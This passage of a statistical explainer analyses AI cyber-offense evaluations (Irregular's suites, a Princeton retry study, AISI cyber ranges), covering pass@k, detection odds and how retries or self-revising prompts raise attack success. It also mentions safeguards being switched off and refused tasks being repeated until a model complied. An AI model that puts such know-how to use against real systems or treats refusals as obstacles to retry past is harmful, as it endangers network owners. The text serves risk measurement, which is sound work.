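The average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the scenarios, and the count is compatible with any average from just above zero to 90%. Together, they imply that Astra averaged about 66% on the nine scenarios it solved at least once, since the tenth adds nothing to the average. Astra can have succeeded on every attempt in at most five of those nine, and it must have succeeded on more than half of its attempts in at least three.

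The same calculation for earlier models, using figures from OpenAI's system cards, shows two kinds of progress:

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Average on solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11% | 5 of 11 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 | 66% |

Astra solved nine scenarios to Sol's six and was also more reliable on the ones it solved. The three-scenario difference is weak evidence by itself. Even if Astra solved everything Sol did, three extra scenarios would all favour the same model 25% of the time by chance. The rise in the average is more convincing because the average uses every attempt.

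Neither Irregular nor OpenAI gives the number of attempts per scenario. If it was the same for every scenario, it must be at least seven, because no smaller number can produce an average that rounds to 59% across ten scenarios. With seven attempts per scenario for both models, random variation between attempts would give the difference between their averages a standard error of at most 8.5 points. The measured difference was 32 points, too large for this variation to explain.

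The missing number of attempts matters more for the count of solved scenarios. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a scenario on each attempt has a 52% chance of solving it at least once in seven attempts and an 88% chance in 20. If Astra failed the tenth scenario seven times, its true success rate there could still be as high as 41%. The success rate is easier to report clearly when a test focuses on one scenario, as with the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts there, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

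Irregular says in *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the benchmark's design, that it has not fully explored how sampling settings affect the results. The best temperature can depend on the number of attempts, so one setting may not suit both the average success rate and the count of solved challenges.

Irregular also tested Astra on its Atomic Challenges, which are shorter tasks. Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. It averaged 100% on network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on avoiding detection, so both unsolved tasks must have been about avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 had averaged 73% in that category nine months earlier, but Irregular may have changed the tasks since then, so the scores don't show that Astra is worse at it. The figures for GPT-5.2 come from a "v1" suite, and those for GPT-5.4 from a subset of the challenges.

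### Why Sol did as well on Hard challenges as on Easy ones

Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. Sol solved 34 of its 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol's success rate rises slightly with the labelled difficulty of the challenges, although it should fall. Irregular assigns the difficulty levels before any model attempts the challenges. A CTF designer can judge difficulty from the intended solution, but a FrontierCyber challenge may have several ways in, or none that anyone knows of. Irregular therefore estimates difficulty from features such as the programming language, the system's complexity and the number of steps an attack would probably need. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*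 warns that a predicted score can be wrong and that results should be read across the whole suite. Sol may be unable to find any weakness in a challenge labelled Easy, and there may be an overlooked flaw in one labelled Hard.

Chance is also part of the explanation. Irregular doesn't publish how many challenges each level has. One set of counts that would reproduce every published figure, though not the only one, is 43 Easy, 110 Medium and 66 Hard. With those counts, the exact 95% intervals for Sol's rate would be 5–28% for Easy, 9–24% for Medium and 9–28% for Hard. Sol's true rate could therefore fall steadily with difficulty and still produce the results in the table.

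Astra's results suggest that the labels separate Easy challenges from the rest for a strong model, but there is little evidence that they separate Medium from Hard. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges and 30% of the Medium ones, a gap too large to be chance given the approximate number of challenges at each level. Its higher score on Hard than on Medium could be chance.

Difficulty levels predicted success much better on Irregular's older, purpose-built tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on the hard Atomic tasks until mid-2025.

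Seven failures are also too few to show that Astra can't solve Elite challenges. If these seven are a fair sample, Astra might still solve as many as 41% of Elite challenges. Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge for FrontierCyber either, so it is unclear how many retries the 86 successes required.

The overall comparison between the models is more reliable because both faced the same version of the suite. Irregular also requires models to be tested at the same time, since a newly published flaw can make a challenge easier within months.

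### Cost per success

Irregular also reports what success costs. It defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, so the price of each success includes the failures. If attempts cost c on average and succeed with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published these figures from Irregular, assuming the same prices as for GPT-5:

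| Category | Average success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | $3.70 |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 83% | $10.80 |
| Evasion | 73% | $12.90 |

Cost per success can rank agents differently than success rate does. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time at $2 per attempt costs an average of $10 per success, while one that succeeds 80% of the time at $20 per attempt costs $25. An attacker who can retry as often as needed would prefer the first agent, despite its much lower pass@1 score.

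The $3.70 for network attacks is the average cost of an attempt, because every attempt succeeded. In the other categories, the cost per success also includes failed attempts, and their cost depends on when the tester stops them. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per attempt. Stopping hopeless attempts sooner would lower the cost per success without making the model any better.

These averages exclude unsolved tasks. Cost per success is undefined for a task with no successes, and the GPT-5.2 figures cover only solved challenges. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, at $5 per attempt, and succeeds every time on five tasks and never on the other five. Its average cost per success on the solved tasks is $5, but the tester spent $500 for 50 successes, or $10 each.

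Now suppose a better agent also solves a sixth task once in ten attempts. That task costs $50 per success, which raises the average over solved tasks from $5 to $12.50. The agent has improved, but it looks more than twice as expensive. Dividing total cost by total successes avoids this problem, giving $9.80 for the better agent, but that figure depends on how many impossible tasks the suite contains. A tester should therefore publish the number of unsolved tasks and the amount spent on them alongside either figure.

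OpenAI reports that Irregular estimated GPT-6 Astra's cost per successful solution at about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Better reliability could account for much of this. On CyScenarioBench, average success rose from 27% to 59%, which would cut the cost per success to 46% of Sol's even if attempts cost the same. Irregular itself writes that "successful runs" were substantially less expensive, which could be a different measure. If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts at $5 each, the successful run costs $5 but the cost per success is $50.

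An attacker with a fixed budget may also run out of money before succeeding. If each attempt costs $5 and has a 10% chance of success, the expected cost of a success is $50. An attacker with twice that amount can make 20 attempts, and there is a 12% chance that all of them fail.

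## Attackers who can retry: the Princeton study

An attacker who can afford 20 attempts can make them only if the target allows that many. Someone who has copied a program can attack the copy as often as they like, but a login page may lock them out after a few wrong passwords. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, start from this difference and measure how much an attacker can gain from a small amount of computing power. They released the study in May 2025 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

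### Resettable targets and targets that remember

Wei and colleagues divide targets into "non-stateful" and "stateful". An attacker can copy a non-stateful target, such as a program file on their own computer, or return it to its starting state. Every attempt then starts from the same point, and an attacker who fails loses only time and money. A stateful target keeps traces of earlier attempts, which affect later ones. For example, it may lock an account, block the attacker's address or start recording more activity. Wei and colleagues allow an attacker only one attempt at a stateful target.

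An attacker can gather information about a live system, build a copy and practise on it before attacking the real one. Wei and colleagues therefore separate the computing power used to improve the agent beforehand from that used during the attack. Practice helps only as far as the copy resembles the original. If an agent has an 80% chance of defeating the copy, and an attack that defeats the copy has a 50% chance of working on the live system, the overall chance of success is 40%.

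### Where the gain of 40% came from

The study used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a medium-sized coding model from 2024 with downloadable weights. Wei and colleagues tested it on three CTF suites: Cybench, the university-level NYU CTF (200 tasks), and the easier InterCode CTF. They dropped 10 of InterCode's 100 tasks because of faults such as dead servers and missing files. They split the remaining 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. By default, the agent made 12 attempts per task with up to 20 rounds in each.

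The attacker had a budget of 8 hours on an H100 GPU, or about $36 at cloud prices. It got no help from experts or stronger models. Its only feedback was what happened during the attempts and whether the flag was correct.

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 InterCode test tasks per attempt. The best use of the budget raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, a gain of about 23 percentage points.

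The study's appendix gives the average number of tasks left unsolved after each kind of change:

| Change to the agent | Attempts per task | Unsolved, of 36 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.1 or 16.2 | 58% or 55% |
| Up to 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Further training on its own successes | 1 | 16.8 | 53% |
| Revised workflow | 1 | 13.2 | 63% |
| None | 10 | 7.0 | 80.6% |
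| Prompt revised after each failure | 10 | 6.7 | 81.4% |

The two figures for a single attempt by the unmodified agent come from different parts of the analysis.

Most of the 40% gain comes from counting ten attempts instead of one. The unmodified agent reached 80.6% in ten attempts, which is 39% above the baseline. The 40% gain therefore applies only to targets that can be reset. An attacker with one try at a live system would have gained much less, since the best single-attempt result in the table, from a revised workflow, is between 5 and 8 points above the unmodified agent.

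Each single-attempt average comes from five to ten attempts per task, so chance could explain a difference of one task. This uncertainty affects the comparison between the original and a version trained further on 33 successful attempts. The main text reports that the trained version consistently beat the original, but in the appendix it failed slightly more tasks. Training also used 7.1 of the 8 hours. Allowing more than 40 rounds did not help, partly because the agent often repeated the same command until it ran out of rounds.

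The budget comparison covers only the easiest of the three suites. On the other two, the agent failed an average of 37.4 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 193.5 of the 200 NYU tasks per attempt, and raising the number of rounds from 10 to 30 added fewer than two solved tasks on either suite. A 40% relative gain also can't carry over to today's models on the same tests, because an agent that already solves more than 71% of a suite can't improve by that much.

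### What pass@k takes for granted

Pass@k describes an attacker with k attempts, provided that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, every attempt starts afresh, and the agent doesn't learn between attempts.

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking usually meets the condition about recognising success, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. The condition can fail badly in other fields. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer maths problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they had to pick one answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

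Attackers can also be wrong about success, for instance when a defender plants a decoy, but an imperfect check can still be useful. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that its method for dividing a fixed budget among many problems keeps its advantage as long as the rates of false alarms and missed successes add up to less than 100%.

Feedback on whether an answer is correct helps more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. On a set of expert questions, resubmission added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent can test its own work, this feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. The comparison did not include cyber tasks.

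*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the standard estimates of both pass@k and pass^k require earlier attempts to leave everything outside the agent unchanged for later ones. A target that keeps changes from earlier attempts violates this requirement. For example, if the first failure locks the account, the next nine attempts are worthless, and a pass@10 measured on fresh copies of the target is much too high.

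Learning has the opposite effect. The standard formula averages over groups of attempts as if their order didn't matter, but an agent that learns should do better on its tenth attempt than on its first. Wei and colleagues therefore could not use the formula for revised prompts and had to run each sequence of attempts in order. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k also neither predicts an agent's performance after further training nor sets a limit on it.

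### Why each doubling of attempts adds less

Brown and colleagues found that success over a whole suite often follows a power law in the number of attempts:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the suite. A larger a means a lower score on the first attempt, and a smaller b means that retries help more slowly. (Wei and colleagues print the law with a sign error, under which the score would fall as attempts increase.)

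A curve through the Princeton results for one and ten attempts has a = 0.54 and b = 0.40, and is within 2 points of the results in between. The last three rows are extrapolations.

| Attempts | Measured | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 74% | 73% |
| 8 | 79% | 79% |
| 16 | – | 84% |
| 32 | – | 87% |
| 64 | – | 90% |

Increasing the number of attempts per task from one to two adds 10 points, while increasing it from 32 to 64 would add about 3.

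On any single task, the chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, shrinks much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the slower decline across many tasks to differences between those tasks. The agent solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on tasks it has very little chance of solving. An agent needs 5 attempts for a 95% chance of solving a task with p = 50%, 59 attempts if p = 5%, and 598 if p = 0.5%.

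If the success probabilities in a suite are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. On a single task with p = 50%, nine attempts would leave only a 0.2% chance of failure. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, the power law with exponent b appears when the number of tasks with a success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. The even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = 0.4, as in the Princeton results, the suite has many more tasks that the agent can barely do.

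The power law doesn't fit two cases. If an agent has a reasonable chance of solving every task, its score rises faster than a power law. If some tasks are impossible for it, its score levels off below 100%, while the law always approaches 100%. A tester with 12 attempts per task can't tell a task with p = 1% from an impossible one, so extrapolating to hundreds of attempts depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks.

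### Learning from a failed attempt

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who changes the prompt after each failure. The same model reads the log of the failed attempt and writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try next. The note is then added to the next prompt. This method raised the score more within the budget than the other four they compared. They conclude that pass@k from plain resampling understates what an attacker could do, since even this simple form of learning did better.

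| Attempts | Unsolved with plain resampling | Unsolved with revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

These figures support the conclusion only weakly. The first attempt is the same in both methods, because there is no failure to learn from yet, so the gap of 1.1 tasks in the first row must be chance. That gap is larger than any lead the revised prompts later have. On the other hand, the revised prompts finished ahead despite starting behind.

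Revision also uses more compute. The study estimates that 8 GPU hours allow up to 33 plain attempts per task or 15 revised ones. If both trends continued beyond ten attempts, 33 plain attempts would solve about 87% of the tasks and 15 revised ones about 84%. This extrapolation is rough, but it means that either method could solve more tasks under a fixed compute budget.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence a year later in *CyberEvolver*. They tested four newer open models on university-level CTFs, simulated break-ins and known weaknesses in web applications. They ran the web tests both with and without a description for the agent, which gave 16 combinations of model and test. After each failure, their system diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites parts of the scaffold, including the prompts, stored knowledge and handling of command output. It keeps several versions of the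 agent and develops the most promising ones. They allowed the system at most 16 attempts per task and compared it with 16 plain attempts by the original agent.

Plain resampling added about 7 points on average when attempts rose from 1 to 4, but only another 1.4 from 4 to 16. The system that rewrites its scaffold scored 13.6 points higher than the 16 plain attempts. It led in all 16 combinations, by 5 to 39 points, and used 17.5% fewer tokens. The smallest leads amount to only two tasks, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

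But learning does not always help. Fan and colleagues also tried ACE, a simpler method in which the agent keeps a shared written playbook for all tasks. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer tasks in four attempts with the playbook than it would have in four plain attempts. A separate playbook for each target worked better. With one of the models and 16 attempts per task, it beat plain resampling by 4 and 8 points on two tests and lost by 6 on a third. Pass@k can therefore understate the success of an attacker whose agent learns well, but testers cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount.

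Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has levelled off. They also recommend separate assessments for targets that can be reset and targets that keep changes from earlier attempts. *The "Bubble" of Risk* uses "bubble" to mean the range of results around a published score that an attacker could reach with modest changes. The size of the bubble depends on the attacker's budget.

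### Which measure fits which attacker

| Attacker's situation | Measure |
|---|---|
| A copied or offline target | pass@k, with k set by the budget |
| One live target that allows one try | pass@1 |
| Many targets, with one try at each | pass@1 × number of targets |
| Every attempt has to work | pass^k |

For a copied target, k is the attacker's budget divided by the cost of an attempt. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so an attacker with $1,000 could afford about 100 attempts at one target. Setting k this way ties the score to a real limit instead of an arbitrary number. It also accounts for the extra attempts that a cheaper model allows on the same budget. In Brown and colleagues' tests on coding tasks, five attempts with an inexpensive DeepSeek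 model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The drawbacks of pass@k grow with k. A high k, such as the 30 in Cybench's pass@30, hides how reliable an agent is, and k can't exceed the number of attempts in the test. Pass@k also underestimates an attacker's success because of learning between attempts, and overestimates it because of differences between the copy and the live system.

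The length of each attempt also matters. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an attacker who shortened the attempts to make more of them would fail those tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared several short attempts with one long one, using the same total number of tokens. The short attempts did best on written questions and worst on tasks in which the agent works in a persistent environment, such as coding. They did not test cyber tasks, but hacking resembles the second group.

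Pass@1 suits a live target that shuts the attacker out after one failure. It gives no credit for a rare lucky success, and it is the easiest of the measures to estimate. But the tested agent may be worse than a real attacker's, because an attacker with a single try has every reason to prepare. The tester can allow for this by first improving the agent on practice tasks, then counting one attempt at each new task. *SelfOp* (2026) uses this design. A GPT-5.4-mini agent edits its own instructions after each batch of 16 practice tasks, and the final score is pass@1 on 80 other tasks. Pass@1 also describes only one attacker. If 20 attackers each have an independent 10% chance against the same system, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%.

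An attacker with many targets doesn't need to retry at any of them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would break into 100 of 10,000 systems on average, although a tester might dismiss a 1% score as failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk similarly, from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the probability of success.

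Multiplying the benchmark success rate by the number of targets gives a good estimate only if the benchmark tasks resemble the targets, and CTF tasks are not a sample of real companies. The result is also an average, which doesn't show how much outcomes could vary. If an attack has a 1% chance of working against each of 1,000 targets, the average number of successes is 10. If the targets are independent, at least one success is almost certain. If they all run the same software, the attack might succeed against all of them or none, which leaves the attacker with a 99% chance of getting nothing. Defenders who warn one another after the first attacks would also lower the success rate for the rest.

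Pass^k fits an operator who can't tolerate a single failure, for example because one alarm would expose a whole operation. It is demanding, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Yao and colleagues contrast it with pass@k, which they see as a measure of discovery. The two metrics can rank models very differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 office tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. The study calculated pass^20 with the shortcut that uses observed success rates, so these values are probably somewhat too high.

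Pass^k is usually too strict a measure of danger because most attackers need only one success. A low pass^k can make a capable agent look harmless. Pass^k also describes repeated attempts at the same task. For an operation with five different steps that are independent, the relevant figure is instead the product of the five success rates.

### A simple model of detection

Many targets allow an attacker some retries, but not unlimited ones. A failed attempt may set off an alarm or pass unnoticed. The following model is an illustration and does not come from any study.

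Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defender detects it with probability d and shuts the attacker out for good. If the failure goes unnoticed, the attacker tries again. Let S be the chance of succeeding before detection. The attacker can succeed at once, or fail unnoticed and be back at the start:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of detecting a failure (d) | S if p = 10% | S if p = 50% |
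|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

When d is 100%, S equals the single-attempt success rate. When d is zero, the attacker always succeeds eventually, as in pass@k with unlimited attempts. Even a modest chance of detection greatly lowers S for a weak agent. This supports one of OpenAI's reasons for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench, which is that defenders may notice repeated attempts.

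The model makes several assumptions:

- The attacker has no limit on time or money.
- All attempts are independent and have the same p and d.
- The attacker recognises success, and detection afterwards comes too late to matter.
- A detected attacker can't return under another identity or from another address.

Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower S. With p and d both at 10%, limiting the agent to 16 attempts lowers S from 53% to 51%, while pass@16 without detection would be 81%. S is also lower if the defender grows more suspicious after each failure, but higher if the agent learns from its failures.

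The formula also needs a separate value of p for each target. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance against half the targets and none against the rest, for an average of 10%. With d at 10%, S averages 36% across the targets, not the 53% the formula gives when p is set to the average.

An agent that rarely sets off alarms can have a better chance of succeeding before detection than a more skilled agent that often does. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt whose failures set off an alarm half the time has a 46% chance of succeeding before it is detected. One with a 10% chance per attempt whose failures set off an alarm only 5% of the time has a 69% chance. Pass@1 and pass@k would both rank the first agent higher. An ordinary CTF task has no defender watching for failed attempts, so testers can use it to estimate p, the chance of success per attempt, but they need another source for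 d, the chance that a failure sets off an alarm.

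## One task, many attempts: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Cyber ranges are closer to a real operation than single CTF tasks, but they are slow and expensive to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has only a few and typically makes about ten attempts at each with a given model. Each range is one task, so the exact interval for a single task applies to the results from each range.

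### Three successes in ten attempts, then six

AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without login details and must reach a protected database, according to The Decoder. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

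| Version of Mythos Preview | Successes | 95% interval | Estimated pass@5 | pass@5 at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 92% | 29% to over 99% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 100% | 78% to almost 100% |

The success rate doubled, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The newer version would have needed nine successes in ten for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

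Detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability takes more than 40 attempts with each version. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt with the full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, 40 attempts would cost about $3,400 per version.

Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, provides some further evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI also made ten attempts with the April version, chance alone would produce a gap this large 21% of the time. The newer version did better on both ranges, so a real improvement is more likely than the results from The Last Ones alone suggest, but twenty attempts per version are too few to measure its size.

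The pass@5 column estimates the chance that an attacker with five tries at a copy of the network would succeed at least once. Ten attempts form 252 groups of five. With three successes, 21 of those groups contain no success, so the estimate is 92%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 83%. On a large suite, errors in the estimates for individual tasks partly cancel out, but a range is a single task, so its error is not averaged out. At the lower end of the interval for the success rate, the attacker would fail all five tries 71% of the time, and at the upper end almost never.

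The newer version failed four of its ten attempts, so every group of five contains at least one success and the estimated pass@5 is 100%. The true pass@5 could be lower. It would be 78% for an agent that solved the range in 26% of attempts. The same ten results give an estimated pass^5 of 2%, because only six of the 252 possible groups contain five successes.

### Two published results for GPT-5.5

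The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's post from May gives 3 of 10. AISI's figure is better to use, though the post does not explain the difference. AISI may have made new attempts or changed how it scored an old one.

One success more or less has little effect on the interval, which runs from 3% to 56% for two successes and from 7% to 65% for three. The estimated pass@5 changes more, rising from 78% to 92%. With three successes, GPT-5.5 ties with the April version of Mythos Preview. With two, it appears slightly behind, although ten attempts per model are too few to detect a difference that small.

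### What the average number of steps adds

In a count of completed attacks, an agent that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that never gets past step 1. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete attacks, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average.

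The average number of steps completed does not show how many attempts finished. Ten attempts that average 22 steps could all have stopped at step 22, or six could have finished while the other four stopped at step 7. An attacker who needs the database would get it only in the second case.

The completion rate is also more sensitive to small changes in skill than the average number of steps completed. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failed step ended the attempt. A 96.3% success rate on each step would give a 30% chance of completing the attack and an average of 18 completed steps. Raising the rate to 98.4% would double the chance of completion to 60% but raise the average only to 25 steps.

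Real steps differ in difficulty, and a hard one early in the chain can hide what an agent could do later. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI points out that the result is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability or inability to attack industrial equipment. A range with starting points at several stages would let testers measure the later steps separately.

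GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that this pattern does not show whether the agent lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

### Why the shaded band is not a confidence interval

AISI plots the average number of steps against the tokens spent and shades the area between the worst and best attempts. The shaded band shows how much individual attempts differed. It could be mistaken for a confidence interval, which would show how uncertain the average is.

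Extra attempts usually narrow a confidence interval, but they never narrow a band from minimum to maximum, which widens whenever a new attempt falls outside it. The band's coverage also depends on the number of attempts. The chance that an agent's next attempt falls outside the band is up to 33% after five attempts and up to 2 in 11, or 18%, after ten.

This matters for AISI's chart because the number of attempts differs between models and, for some models, changes partway along the line. AISI made 15 attempts with each of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at up to 10 million tokens, but only five at up to 100 million. If the final step counts followed a bell curve, going from 15 attempts to five would shrink the band by about a third on average, but would more than double the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean. A reader who mistook the band for a confidence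 interval would think the results became more certain where AISI had less data.

The average can also jump at 10 million tokens because ten of the 15 attempts are no longer included beyond that point, which AISI marks with a dashed line. In a later chart, some lines show a model's best attempt instead of its average over ten attempts. Those lines help show what a model can sometimes do, but they are not comparable with another model's average.

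### One long attempt or two short ones

Models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that a larger budget would improve results further. In its posts on The Last Ones, AISI does not test whether an attacker would do better with one attempt of 100 million tokens or two fresh attempts of 50 million each.

Whether two short attempts are better than one long one depends on how early the successes come. If a is the chance of completing the attack within 50 million tokens and b the chance within 100 million, two independent short attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − a)², compared with b for one long attempt. With b at 30%, as estimated for Mythos Preview in April, the two options are equally likely to succeed when a is about 16%.

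| Chance of success within 50 million tokens | Two short attempts | One long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 19% | 30% |
| 16% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 36% | 30% |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a, the chance of success within the first 50 million tokens, precisely enough to choose between one long attempt and a restart. If one of the three successes had come within those tokens, the estimate would be 10% and the long attempt would look better, but with two it would be 20% and the restart would look better.

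Restarting discards everything the agent has gained, including access to machines deep in the network. This is a heavy loss on a chain of 32 steps, and it fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that short attempts did worst on tasks in a persistent environment. But a restart also lets the agent drop a mistaken idea that it would otherwise keep following.

Where attempts stop suggests which effect is stronger. If ten attempts all stall at step 11, another probably will too. If they stop at ten different steps, the agent can evidently get past each obstacle some of the time, so restarting is more promising. AISI could publish the final step of every attempt in one line of text.

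The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt with Opus 4.6 would cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek, but those retries help only if DeepSeek has some chance of finishing. It completed fewer steps on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its chance of finishing were 0.1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 71 attempts would be only about 7%.

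### A three-point lead on expert tasks

AISI also runs a suite of 95 shorter, CTF-like tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch reports average success rates on the expert level of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

AISI's April charts for this level show averages over five attempts per task. If AISI used five attempts again, the four scores are consistent with 21 tasks, with 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would then be three successful attempts. AISI scored Mythos Preview at 73% in April, so that model's score changed by more than the gap between the two models. AISI may have used different tasks or made new attempts.

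The right margin of error for these scores depends on whether it should cover only repeat attempts at the same tasks or also the choice of tasks. With 21 tasks and five attempts at each, a 95% margin for GPT-5.5 that covers only repeat attempts would be between zero and about 9 points. It would be zero if the agent solved each task either every time or never, and 9 points if all the tasks were equally hard. A margin that also covers the choice of tasks would be between 9 and 19 points, and would be highest if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

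An unlabelled "±8" after such a score would therefore be ambiguous. If it is a 95% margin, it could reflect the variation between attempts alone. If it is one standard error, which is about half the width of a 95% margin, it could also include the variation from the choice of tasks. Under either reading, a lead of less than 3 points is well within the noise. The lead of about 20 points over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is much harder to explain by chance because all the models faced the same tasks.

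AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. It states that the shaded bands around this estimate cover the middle 50% and 95% of results from resampling both the tasks and the attempts 1,000 times. Unlike the bands on the charts of steps completed, these are uncertainty estimates. They extend very far upwards for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of them on every attempt.

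AISI's handling of refusals also affects its success rates. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, as it sometimes did, AISI repeated the attempt until the model complied. By contrast, Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures on Cybench. AISI's approach suits estimating what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker would ask again.

### Twelve successes in twelve attempts

By late 2026, AISI had built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest of them. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research section. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted attack route, so nobody knew beforehand whether an agent could succeed.

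AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The table combines the results with median times and costs from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Attempts solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
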